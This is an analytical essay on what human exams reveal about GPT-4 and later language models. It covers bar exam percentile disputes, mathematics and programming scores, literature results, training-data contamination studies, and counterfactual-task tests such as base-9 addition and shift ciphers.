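| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and performance tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
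| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The 15th percentile for writing is the least reliable of these estimates. Martínez excluded everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, on the assumption that they had all failed the exam, which he acknowledged was implausible. Some people pass with weak essays and strong multiple-choice answers, as GPT-4 did. But even if the true figure were several points higher, GPT-4's writing would still rank low among lawyers.

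He also had doubts about the written score. Real examiners use a detailed rubric, train for the job and practise on 30 sample essays until they agree with each other. Katz and Bommarito's team used no rubric, reported no training in bar exam grading and knew whose answers they were marking, although they did show some samples blind to other lawyers. A small grading error would matter, because if GPT-4 deserved nine points fewer for its writing, it would drop to the 31st percentile of July candidates on the written half. Its low marks on other essay exams give some reason to suspect generous grading.

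The multiple-choice score held up much better. Martínez ran that part 50 times and got an average of 75.6%, almost exactly the original figure. He also found that GPT-4 got 70.9% right when the prompt only asked it to answer the question, and 79.5% when the prompt included worked examples and detailed instructions. Among July candidates, those scores are at the 70th and 95th percentiles.

Katz and Bommarito rejected the criticism, telling Reuters (*Stellar or so-so?*, 2023) that the 90th percentile was conservative because they had discarded some high essay scores and had compared GPT-4 with candidates from before the pandemic, which may have set law students back. Neither point justifies comparing GPT-4 with February test takers, and Martínez's July chart, from 2018, also predates the pandemic. "Top 10% of test takers" is therefore misleading, and a percentile in the 60s is fairer. The claim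 that GPT-4 passed is much better supported, since its score was 27 or 28 points above the most common pass mark.

### Law in 2025 and 2026

Later models have improved greatly on multiple-choice law exams but less clearly on written ones. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) tested models on Indian exams for law school and judicial posts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scores on all four multiple-choice exams, by an average of 25 points on the one for senior judges in Delhi. It did worse on three written papers from the exam for advocates who file cases in India's Supreme Court. All five graders gave its answers a lower total than the human answers, but the gap ranged from 9 to 50 points, so its size is uncertain.

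*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a study based on a Polish legal exam, reviews results from several countries and concludes that models do surprisingly well on multiple choice but struggle with open-ended tasks. It also warns against using one model to grade another's legal reasoning. In January 2026, *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* reported that a model had passed that exam in its original question format for the first time. The developers had fine-tuned the model for the exam and prompted it to check its own answers, but left the essay part for future work.

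*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (August 2026) comes closer to a problem that lawyers meet in practice. Courts often have to apply the version of a statute that was in force when the events took place, even if the legislature has since changed it. The test included cases governed by the current version and cases governed by an older one. All nine model configurations in the main test scored above 70% on current-law cases and below 25% on old-law cases. The newer GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 models also did worse on old-law cases than on current-law ones. More computation didn't reliably help, since one GPT-5.6 model scored 41% at its lowest effort setting and 33% at its highest.

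Access to sources may matter as much as the model. *Thomson* (2026) compares the Thomson model, which had access to licensed legal databases, with five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic that could search the web. Experts who didn't know which system had written each answer preferred Thomson's answers to legal questions, but the results on general questions were mixed. Because Thomson's developers ran the comparison and only Thomson had the databases, the results don't show that it is better at legal reasoning.

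### Mathematics

GPT-4's mathematics scores depended heavily on the type of problem. When it wrote out its working, GPT-4 solved 92.0% of GSM8K, a set of word problems that take a few steps of ordinary arithmetic. OpenAI had included part of the benchmark's separate training set in GPT-4's pretraining data, so the model had been trained on similar problems. GPT-4 also scored 700 out of 800 on SAT Math, which largely tests standard methods that students practise before the exam.

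The AMC 10 is a multiple-choice competition for American pupils in tenth grade and below. It requires little advanced knowledge, but each problem needs an idea that isn't obvious from the question. A correct answer earns 6 points, a blank 1.5 and a wrong answer nothing, and there are 25 questions with five options each. Someone who guessed every answer would therefore average

25 × (1/5) × 6 = 30

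GPT-4 scored 30 on the AMC 10, a school mathematics competition, which is the average score from random guessing. A blank paper would have scored 37.5. On the AMC 12, which is for older pupils and covers more advanced topics, GPT-4 scored 60. It took each paper only once, and the scores differ by the value of five questions, so some of the gap is probably luck. Both results are well below its performance on SAT Math, where it scored at the 89th percentile.

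GPT-4 got a 4 on AP Calculus BC, a school exam at the level of first-year university calculus, which put it around the middle of the human candidates. GPT-3.5 got a 1, the lowest grade. This was one of the largest improvements between the two models in any subject, and it came in an exam that rewards standard techniques.

In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, which was enough for a gold medal. In 2026 the most important results were on problems that no person had solved. The April project news for Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, lists a new proof about off-diagonal Ramsey numbers that OpenAI found with one of its own models. Ramsey numbers measure how large a network must be before certain patterns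 become unavoidable.

In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down by producing infinite speeds. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger version. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that a second announcement overshadowed it that day: Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the problem Bubeck had imagined a future model solving.

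The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the number of primes up to x, written π(x). A formula called the logarithmic integral, Li(x), estimates this number. Up to one million, for example, there are 78,498 primes, and the estimate is about 130 too high. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to saying that the error never grows faster than a fixed multiple of √x × ln x:

|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C × √x × ln x

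for some constant C and every x from 2 upwards. Mathematicians had checked enormous numbers of cases, but no amount of checking could establish this for every x.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, probably more than people have ever written in the language. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day using several checking programs. It has no readable version. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

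No solution had been published, so this result can't be explained as recall of one. It is strong evidence about what a mathematician and a 2026 model can do together, but weaker evidence about what the model can do alone.

### Programming

GPT-4's programming scores also fell sharply as the problems got harder. On LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews, it solved 31 of 41 easy problems (76%), 21 of 80 medium ones (26%) and 3 of 45 hard ones (7%). On HumanEval, which asks a model to write short Python functions from descriptions and runs the code against tests, GPT-4 solved 67.0% of the problems on the first attempt, without seeing any examples.

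An easy LeetCode problem might ask for the two numbers in a list that add up to a given total, which a programmer who knows a few standard tricks can solve in minutes. Hard problems usually require finding an efficient method, making sure it works and handling awkward special cases. Microsoft's team reported that GPT-4 outscored every human user on a mock Amazon interview. The two results are compatible if the interview drew mostly on easier problems, but the interview alone would overstate GPT-4's programming ability.

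Codeforces, which runs programming contests, rates its users with a system like the one for chess. In the standard Elo formula, a player with rating A has an expected score against a player with rating B of

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

With a rating of 392, GPT-4 would have an expected score of about 0.5% against someone rated 1,300. OpenAI calculated the rating by running its models on ten recent programming contests of about six problems each, with ten attempts per problem, and simulating each contest 100 times. In roughly half of the simulations GPT-4 solved nothing, which counted as a rating of zero and pulled the average down. In others it solved a problem or two, and its best single contest was worth around 1,300. The 392 rating is therefore an average of uneven results, and GPT-4 did not perform steadily at that level.

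Newer models soon overcame this weakness. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that o3, one of its "reasoning" models, which write out their working at length, had a Codeforces rating of 2,724, higher than the ratings of more than 99% of human competitors. That September, OpenAI's models solved all twelve problems from the world finals of the main university programming contest, while the best human team solved eleven.

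Researchers have largely moved on from tests like HumanEval. *Thomson*'s developers used it in 2026 only to check that further training hadn't damaged their model's basic programming. For the final evaluation they chose SWE-Bench Pro, in which a model must change large existing software projects, and Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line. These are closer to a programmer's job than a contest is, because the model must navigate code that other people wrote. Thomson scored clearly below the best models on these tests, although its developers judged its average across all subjects to be close to that of the strongest model they tested. Uneven performance across subjects is therefore still common in 2026, at least among models that developers have specialised.

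### Literature

GPT-4 scored one point below perfect on the verbal section of the GRE, a common admission test for American graduate schools. The section's multiple-choice questions test vocabulary and the understanding of short passages. On the writing section, GPT-4 scored 4 out of 6, which is about average. It scored 2 out of 5 on both AP English Literature and AP English Language. GPT-3.5 got the same scores on the writing section and both AP exams.

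In AP English Literature, pupils analyse a poem and a passage of fiction, and argue for an interpretation of a longer work. A good essay explains how particular words produce an effect, and markers give little credit for summary or general remarks. Poor prose probably doesn't fully explain GPT-4's low grade, because it got the top grade in AP US History, where markers hired in the same way also graded essays, although factual multiple-choice questions may have raised that score. GPT-4 may have known a lot about literature but been bad at close reading. It made only one attempt at each essay, graded by one or two people, which is too little evidence to be sure.

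None of these exams includes writing a story or a poem. The best evidence on creative writing comes from blind comparisons, in which readers judge texts without knowing who wrote them. In 2023, Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues took twelve New Yorker stories, summarized each plot in one sentence, and had GPT-4 and two other models write stories of similar length from these summaries. Experienced writers then judged every story on 14 yes-or-no tests, such as whether the characters had depth and whether the ending felt earned. The New Yorker stories passed about 85% of the tests and GPT-4's passed about 28%, though the magazine's stories had also been selected and edited.

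Ordinary readers can reach a very different verdict. In a 2024 study, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed non-experts poems by famous poets, from Chaucer onwards, and poems ChatGPT had written in the same poets' styles. The readers correctly identified the author as human or machine only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance, and on average rated the machine's poems higher. Porter and Machery suggested that the machine's poems were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human ones for incoherence. The study used the older GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, so the way the readers judged poetry probably explains the result at least as much as the model's skill does.

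By 2025, how well a model did in literature also depended on how developers had trained it. Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked graduates of leading creative writing programmes to write short passages in the style of fifty well-known authors, and gave the same task to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When the models had only instructions and examples in the prompt, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages. After the team fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, the experts preferred its passages for both faithfulness to the style and quality of writing.

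This is a striking change from 2023, but imitating an established author in a few hundred words is easier than writing an original story. The model can take the voice from the author's books, and a short passage doesn't need a coherent plot. Still, the result suggests that some of what experts disliked about earlier machine prose was a default style that fine-tuning could remove.

### What can a human exam measure in a machine?

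GPT-4 scored among the best candidates in the country on GRE Verbal but near the bottom in AP English Literature, and it did well on the SAT but no better than guessing on the AMC 10. Such uneven results would be very odd in a person. They support Bender's objection that nobody had established how a model's exam results relate to its other abilities. Until someone does, a score mainly shows how well the model answers the kinds of question in that exam.

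The bar exam also partly tests memory, because candidates sit it without books. Martínez argued that GPT-4 in effect takes it with its books open, because its weights hold so much of its training text. That overstates how reliably a model can recall its training text, but a legal rule that takes a student weeks to memorise may be easy for a model to learn. The performance tests depend less on memory, because every candidate receives the necessary law in the file. GPT-4's score of 4.2 out of 6 on them is arguably better evidence of legal reasoning than its higher multiple-choice score, although it depends on the judgement of two graders who knew they were marking a machine's work.

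Percentiles add another problem because they depend on the other candidates. The same bar exam score can be at the 90th percentile in one group and the 45th in another. Law graduates also don't have much reason to aim for a high score, since they need only pass, so many of those whom GPT-4 outscored may have stopped studying once they felt confident of passing.

Martínez also doubted that the exam measures what lawyers do. It covers general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and its multiple-choice format is unlike legal practice. The cases under old statutes require a skill that such an exam can leave untested. If a client's dispute began before a change in the law, a lawyer has to notice this and apply the earlier version, and a model could get a very high score on a bar exam without being able to do this reliably.

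Exams are more useful for comparing models with each other than with people. GPT-4 and ChatGPT answered the same bar questions for the same graders, who gave them 297 and 213 points respectively. Strict or lenient marking would probably have affected both scores, so the improvement is more trustworthy than either model's rank among people. But GPT-4 scored no higher than ChatGPT in GRE Writing or AP English Literature.

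## Had GPT-4 already seen the test questions?

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. If GPT-4 had been trained on an exam paper and its answer key, its score on that paper might reflect memory. Exam boards keep each new paper secret until the day of the exam so that candidates can't memorise the answers. A candidate who practises on old papers sees perhaps a few hundred questions, forgets most of them, and learns some of the subject. GPT-4's training text included a large part of the public web, where pupils post exam questions and programmers post solutions to contest problems. OpenAI mostly tested it on papers that anyone could already download or buy.

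Because OpenAI kept the training data secret, outsiders had to rely on the company's own search for the questions or find indirect tests.

### OpenAI's search for matching text

OpenAI used a program to compare test questions with GPT-4's pretraining data. The program removed everything except letters and digits from both. It then searched the training text for three random 50-character stretches of each question, or for the whole question if it was shorter than 50 characters, and flagged any question with at least one match. OpenAI then recalculated the score without the flagged questions.

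| Test | Questions flagged | Full score | Score without flagged questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 0% | 298 | 298 |
| SAT Math | 7% | 710 | 700 |
| GRE Verbal | 25% | 169 | 169 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 25% | 67.0% | 65.6% |
| LSAT | 39% | 163 | 169 |
| AP World History | 47% | 4 | 4 |
| AP US History | 73% | 5 | 5 |
| AP English Literature | 92% | 2 | not calculated |

Most scores barely changed, and OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect on the overall results. AP World History was a partial exception, since a version of GPT-4 without image input dropped from 5 to 4. The LSAT score went up because GPT-4 answered only 64% of the flagged multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 84% of the others. This suggests that a flag didn't mean GPT-4 had memorised the answer.

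A flag probably often meant that the training data contained only part of a question, or the question without its answer. The program searched for the text of the questions and ignored the answers, so it could flag a question because its reading passage had appeared somewhere else. It flagged all three essay questions in AP English Literature, although they came from the 2022 exam and most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. The program most likely matched older literary passages or instructions that the examiners reuse. GPT-4 scored only 2 out of 5 on that exam, so any overlap did not lead to a high score.

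HumanEval fits the memory explanation better. If F is GPT-4's score on the flagged quarter of the problems, then

0.25 × F + 0.75 × 65.6 = 67.0

which makes F about 71%. GPT-4 therefore did nearly six points better on problems that the program had found in its training data. Memory could account for that, but so could the flagged problems being easier.

OpenAI deliberately trained GPT-4 on GSM8K's training questions and some from MATH, a harder collection of competition problems. It checked whether GSM8K's separate test questions had also been included, and flagged about 1% of a sample. But it advised readers to treat the 92% score as falling between that of a general model and that of a model tuned for the benchmark. BIG-bench questions got into the training data by accident, and OpenAI left that benchmark out of the reported results.

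### What the search could miss

A search for identical text misses reworded questions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (AI Snake Oil, 2023) that changing a problem's names and numbers would be enough to hide it. They called the search method "superficial and sloppy". OpenAI had already acknowledged that small differences could defeat it.

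*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a reworded GSM8K problem. In the original, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, uses four to bake muffins for her friends and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. In the reworded version, the ducks "produce" the eggs and Janet "consumes" three, but the numbers and the answer are the same. Without spaces, the longest stretch the two versions share is "muffinsforherfriends", at 20 characters, so a search for 50 matching characters would find no match.

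Yang and colleagues fine-tuned small models on reworded test questions to see how much such copies could affect scores. Llama 2 13B, a model from Meta, rose from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, about the same as GPT-4. Training it on Chinese translations of the MMLU questions and answer options raised its MMLU score to 80.9%. The exposure was extreme, since the models went through the reworded MMLU test 16 times. The results show that training on reworded questions can bring a weak model up to GPT-4's scores in a way that text matching won't catch, but they aren't evidence that GPT-4 was trained this way.

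In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how often reworded copies of test questions turn up by accident in the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They searched for training examples close in meaning to test questions, and had another model judge whether learning to solve the example would be enough to solve the question. They found at least one such example for 76% of the problems in a Codeforces test set and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. OpenAI's 50-character search, run on the pairs they had found, caught 6.5% of the Codeforces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs.

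Their definition is broad. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and a model that learned how to do this from another program has arguably just learned to program. But they also found that training on copies of some questions raised scores on questions that had no copy. They fine-tuned three models on ordinary examples mixed with reworded questions from half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, at roughly the rate they had estimated for naturally occurring copies. These models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than models fine-tuned on ordinary examples alone. In most of their experiments, the gains did not carry over to a related benchmark, though the main model scored close to chance on one of those related benchmarks anyway.

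This undermines OpenAI's rescoring. Removing the flagged questions shows the effect of contamination only if the remaining questions are clean. If the training data also contained reworded copies of many remaining questions, or copies of similar questions that helped GPT-4 answer them, the scores with and without the flagged questions would be similar even if contamination had raised both.

### Problems from before and after the cut-off

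Researchers can test whether a model has memorized answers without seeing its training data. Most of GPT-4's data ends in September 2021, and some websites publish new problems every few weeks. A model that relies on skill should do about as well on problems published just after the cut-off as on equally hard ones published just before it.

Soon after GPT-4's release, the programmer Horace He tested it on easy problems from Codeforces. It solved ten out of ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then found that GPT-4 could regularly solve easy problems published before 5 September 2021, but none published after 12 September. Given only a problem's title, it also produced a link to the contest the problem came from, without internet access. These were small, informal tests, but a change in the problems' difficulty is unlikely to explain such a sharp drop within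 a week.

In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) did a much larger study, with 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cut-off and 1,378 from after it. For each problem they counted mentions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a rough measure of how often GPT-4 might have seen it. They estimated how the odds of passing a test case, p / (1 − p), depended on the number of mentions, allowing for difficulty. Each step up a logarithmic scale of mentions raised GPT-4's odds by 4.5% on problems from before the cut-off and had no effect on those from after it.

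That is good evidence of contamination, but the effect is modest. If GPT-4 had a 50% chance of passing, a 4.5% rise in the odds would raise that chance to about 51%. A problem's difficulty mattered far more, both before and after the cut-off, as it does for human programmers.

The results were starker on Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. On the older puzzles, each step up the scale of mentions raised GPT-4's odds of a correct answer by 48%. It solved none of the 70 or so newer ones. But Roberts and colleagues asked GPT-4 for only the final number and didn't let it write and run a program. Few people could answer that way unless they remembered the number. The test is therefore strong evidence about where GPT-4's correct answers came from, but it provides little evidence of how well GPT-4 could program.

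None of this lowers the Codeforces rating of 392 that OpenAI reported, because OpenAI used recent contests. The poor rating is what we would expect if GPT-4 couldn't rely on memory. The bar exam result also looks fairly safe. The written questions date from ten months after the training cut-off, and OpenAI's search found no matches for any part of the exam, though we can be less certain that the multiple-choice practice paper was new to GPT-4.

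### A newly written copy of GSM8K

Most subjects lack a steady supply of dated questions, but researchers can write a new test that closely resembles the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their company, Scale AI, had people write new word problems without help from language models. After checks for errors and answer size, 1,205 problems remained. The team named the test GSM1k and kept it private.

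The comparison works only if the two tests are equally hard. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%. People solved an average of 4.1 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.4 new ones, so the new test may be slightly easier.

Some models did clearly worse on the new test than on the old one. Yi-6B-Chat, a small Chinese model, dropped from 43.7% to 35.7%, the largest fall of any model. Microsoft's Phi-2 fell from 56.6% to 50.4%. GPT-4 scored 91.1% on the old test and 92.3% on the new one, a difference small enough to be chance.

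This is the best evidence that GPT-4's success at grade-school mathematics did not depend on remembering the test. GPT-4 had still been trained on GSM8K's training questions, which the new problems imitate, so the result isn't evidence that it would do as well on a different kind of problem. The models that did worse on the new problems weren't relying only on memory either, since Phi-2 still solved half of them. Zhang and colleagues suspected that contamination was only part of the reason for the drops. Developers may also have collected training data similar to the benchmark, or used GSM8K scores to choose which version of a model to release.

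The new test covers one narrow subject. Nobody has published a comparable copy of the LSAT or the AP World History exam with GPT-4's score on it, and nobody outside OpenAI is likely to now that the company has withdrawn the original model.

### Tests made from recent questions

Researchers have since turned the before-and-after method into regular benchmarks. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) describes two of them, LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, which collect recently released questions and programming problems. *Uncheatable Eval* is itself a test of this kind, but it measures how well a base model predicts newly published text instead of using questions.

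GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, shows the same pattern. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) tested it on programming tasks from before and after its training cut-off. In Java it solved 52.0% of the older tasks but only 32.8% of the newer ones, and in Scala its success rate dropped by about 14 points, to 21.6%. In Haskell and OCaml, which are rarer in training data, the rate was low in both periods. These results are consistent with contamination, though the newer tasks may also have been harder.

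The method is getting harder to use because developers now train on very recent data. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists training cut-offs as late as June 2026 for Anthropic's models, which left only a few months of new problems by the autumn. Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Qwen, gave no date in the documents the review covered. The review also cites a test on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of real software bugs. Given only a bug's description, models could name the faulty file up to 76% of the time, compared with up to 53% for projects outside the set, probably because they had memorised some of the projects in it.

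A model may have seen test questions published after its stated training cut-off. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a cut-off of January 2025, and an agent built on it got a perfect score on the theory paper of the International Physics Olympiad held that July. But the model came out in February 2026, and *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) explains that the cut-off usually applies to pretraining and that developers can add newer material during fine-tuning. A test is only certain to be new to a model if it appears after the model does, as the 2025 mathematical Olympiad problems did for the systems that won gold-medal scores on them.

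Another option is to keep the questions private. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) compared twenty models on questions about company reports. The test's creator had kept the questions off the web until publication. This method works only until the creator releases the questions, and outsiders can't check them before then.

Developers' own checks have not improved much since GPT-4. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open-source models, the developers searched their training data for any run of eight words or word pieces that matched a benchmark question. They found matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the data, and acknowledged that the search would miss paraphrases and translations. Other developers seem to have been less careful. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that some base models could reproduce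 complete test questions and reference answers that weren't in the prompt. When the team gave no credit for those questions, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed.

### Problems that nobody has solved

An unsolved problem is a better test than a recent question because it has no published answer for a model to copy. The proofs of 2026 are therefore better evidence of ability than any exam score, but no such evidence exists for GPT-4.

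Even when a problem is unsolved, the literature may contain most of the steps a model needs, such as a method that worked on a similar problem or a partial result that needs one more idea. Human mathematicians rely on these too, so using them shouldn't count against a model, but a proof that joins two known results is a smaller achievement than one that needs a new method. Sometimes a problem only seems open because specialists overlooked a published solution.

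Unpublished work is harder to rule out as a source. A mathematician may describe a promising approach in a prompt, or a developer may train a model on users' conversations that contain one. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show who thought of the steps. Finding out would require the prompts, the model's working and the training data, and developers rarely publish all three.

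## Does GPT-4's ability survive when a familiar task is changed?

Someone who understands addition can add in an unfamiliar number system after a short explanation. In base 10, the everyday system, 27 + 62 = 89. Base 9 has no digit for nine, so we carry at nine instead of ten, but the method is otherwise the one children learn at school. If 27 and 62 are base-9 numbers, the right-hand column is 7 + 2, which makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. The left-hand column is 2 + 6 plus the carried 1, which makes nine again, so the answer is 100.

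Base-9 addition is a counterfactual task, meaning a familiar task with one rule changed. Such tasks can expose a weakness unrelated to leaked questions. A model that has never seen a particular sum may still have learned a procedure that works only in base 10. If it has learned a general method, changing the base should make little difference.

### Eleven tasks with a changed rule

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested GPT-4 on eleven pairs of familiar and counterfactual tasks. They treat a task as a function f that turns an input into an answer under a set of conditions w. For addition, the input is a pair of numbers and w is the base. They then compare

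accuracy on f under the usual w − accuracy on f under the changed w

If the two versions are equally hard, a large gap suggests that the model's method depends on the usual conditions. A model might also fail because it misunderstood the instructions, so the team added a simple comprehension check for each change. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one, and GPT-4 answered 90% correctly.

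The table gives some of the results, all with a prompt that asked GPT-4 to think step by step.

| Task | What changed | Usual version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Predicting a Python program's output | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |
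| Giving objects' coordinates | Compass directions rotated by 180° | 98.0% | 9.0% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Completing a trio in the card game SET | One matching rule reversed | 100% | 61% |
| Naming a note in a well-known tune | A different key | 64.3% | 44.9% |

GPT-4 also did worse at drawing when the task was changed. People accepted 86% of its ordinary drawings of objects, but only 51% when it had to draw the objects upside down, and its upside-down unicorns were hard to recognise. Microsoft's researchers had shown that GPT-4 could restore the horn to a mirrored unicorn, but that task involved repairing an existing drawing, whereas this one required planning the whole picture in an unusual orientation.

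Still, GPT-4 stayed above chance on most of the changed tasks. Its 38.6% accuracy on base-9 sums is too high to be the result of guessing. On the yes-or-no chess questions, where guessing would score 50%, it was close to chance. It scored perfectly on the chess comprehension check, so it could identify where the knights and bishops stood, but it could barely use that information four moves later.

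GPT-4's scores depended more on how common a version of the task was than on how close it was to the usual one. GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, which programmers often use. It did worse in bases 9 and 11 (38.6% and 56.5%), which are closer to base 10 but rarely used. When the team swapped north and south on the map, GPT-4 scored 71%, compared with 23% when they swapped east and west. They suspected this was because some plotting software already flips the vertical axis.

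GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose sharply, to 88.4%, when the prompt included 16 worked examples. Wu and colleagues stressed that a gap remained, but the improvement is also evidence that GPT-4 has some general ability. Sixteen examples can't cover the thousands of possible sums, so GPT-4 must have had most of a general method and failed to apply it reliably without help. The team concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

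The changed versions may also be a little harder. Base-9 sums have slightly more digits on average, and a musician asked for a note in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then convert it. Wu and colleagues didn't test people, but they expected people to do worse on the changed tasks when rushed and to catch up if they had enough time.

People reason better about familiar things. In a standard puzzle, people see four cards and must decide which to turn over to check a rule such as "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other". In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox found that almost none of their students could solve it, but about three quarters solved a logically identical puzzle about checking drinkers' ages. A lower score on an unfamiliar version of a task therefore doesn't show that a model can't reason, just as it doesn't show that those students couldn't.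 But GPT-4 lost 60 points when arithmetic was switched to base 9, and a numerate adult with a pencil and the rules would probably not lose that many.

### Rare ciphers and unlikely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why a model might be able to do one version of a task but not another that is just as easy. GPT-4 had spent most of its training predicting internet text, so they expected it to do best on tasks that are common online and when the correct answer is a likely sequence of words.

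Their clearest test used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. To decode a message with a shift of 3, you move every letter back three places. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and at least half with a shift of 13. It decoded only 2% with a shift of 2, and less than 3% with all remaining shifts.

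This pattern is mostly explained by how often each shift appears online, not by difficulty. Explanations of ciphers often use a shift of 1, Julius Caesar used 3, and people on internet forums use 13 to hide text. When GPT-4 was given a message with a shift of 12 that decodes to "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The mistake is fluent English, so a reader without the original would have no reason to doubt it.

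GPT-4 also did worse when simpler tasks were changed. It formed a word from the first letters of a list of words 76% of the time, but from the second letters only 3% of the time. It correctly applied the formula (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, in 33% of cases, but never got (7/5)x + 31 right. GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of the words in a separate test, so an inability to spell doesn't explain its failures with letters.

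The likelihood of the answer mattered even when the task stayed the same. On one cipher, GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the hidden message was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was a jumble such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Bayes' rule shows how this could happen:

p(message | code) ∝ p(code | message) × p(message)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate message fits the code, and the second measures how likely the message is as English. For someone who decodes accurately, only one message fits, so the second factor is irrelevant. If a model can't decode some of the letters reliably, several messages remain possible, and it tends to produce the most natural one. This tendency is useful for reading bad handwriting, but it causes errors when the correct message is unusual.

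A year later the team repeated many of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that the gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared. When asked to form words from second letters, o1-preview was right 99.9% of the time. But it needed far more reasoning to do this than to use first letters, and the gap returned on harder versions of the tasks. For example, when every word began with "i", o1-preview was better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

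The drop in accuracy on unlikely answers persisted more clearly. On shift ciphers, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. McCoy and colleagues suggested letting models run code for such tasks, since a decoding program works equally well however likely the message is. Current models can do this, so the weakness matters less in practice.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the base-9 test on a reasoning model. The models that produced new mathematical proofs in 2026 can almost certainly do two-digit addition in base 9, and o1-preview's success with rare tasks supports that expectation.

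### Transparent bags and a cat on a box

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend. Psychologists test it with stories in which a character believes something false. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman took stories that GPT-3.5 had passed and changed a detail or two in each. He did this before GPT-4's release, so his results are about the older model.

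In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, but she reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly gave a 99% probability that she believes the bag contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still gave chocolate 95%. It gave chocolate 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 87% even when she had packed the popcorn and written the label herself.

Another was the story of the cat that Mark moves from a basket to a box while John is away, a version of which later impressed Peter Lee at Microsoft. GPT-3.5 correctly answered where John would think the cat was. But when Ullman asked where Mark thought it was, GPT-3.5 gave the basket a 99% probability, although Mark had moved the cat himself. GPT-4 answered correctly about Mark in Microsoft's version, so it could handle at least one question of a kind that GPT-3.5 had got wrong.

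The wider evidence on GPT-4 is mixed. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 matched people on tests of understanding false beliefs and beat them at interpreting irony. In other work it describes, GPT-4 passed a test based on a standard story about what one person thinks another believes, but sometimes failed reworded versions.

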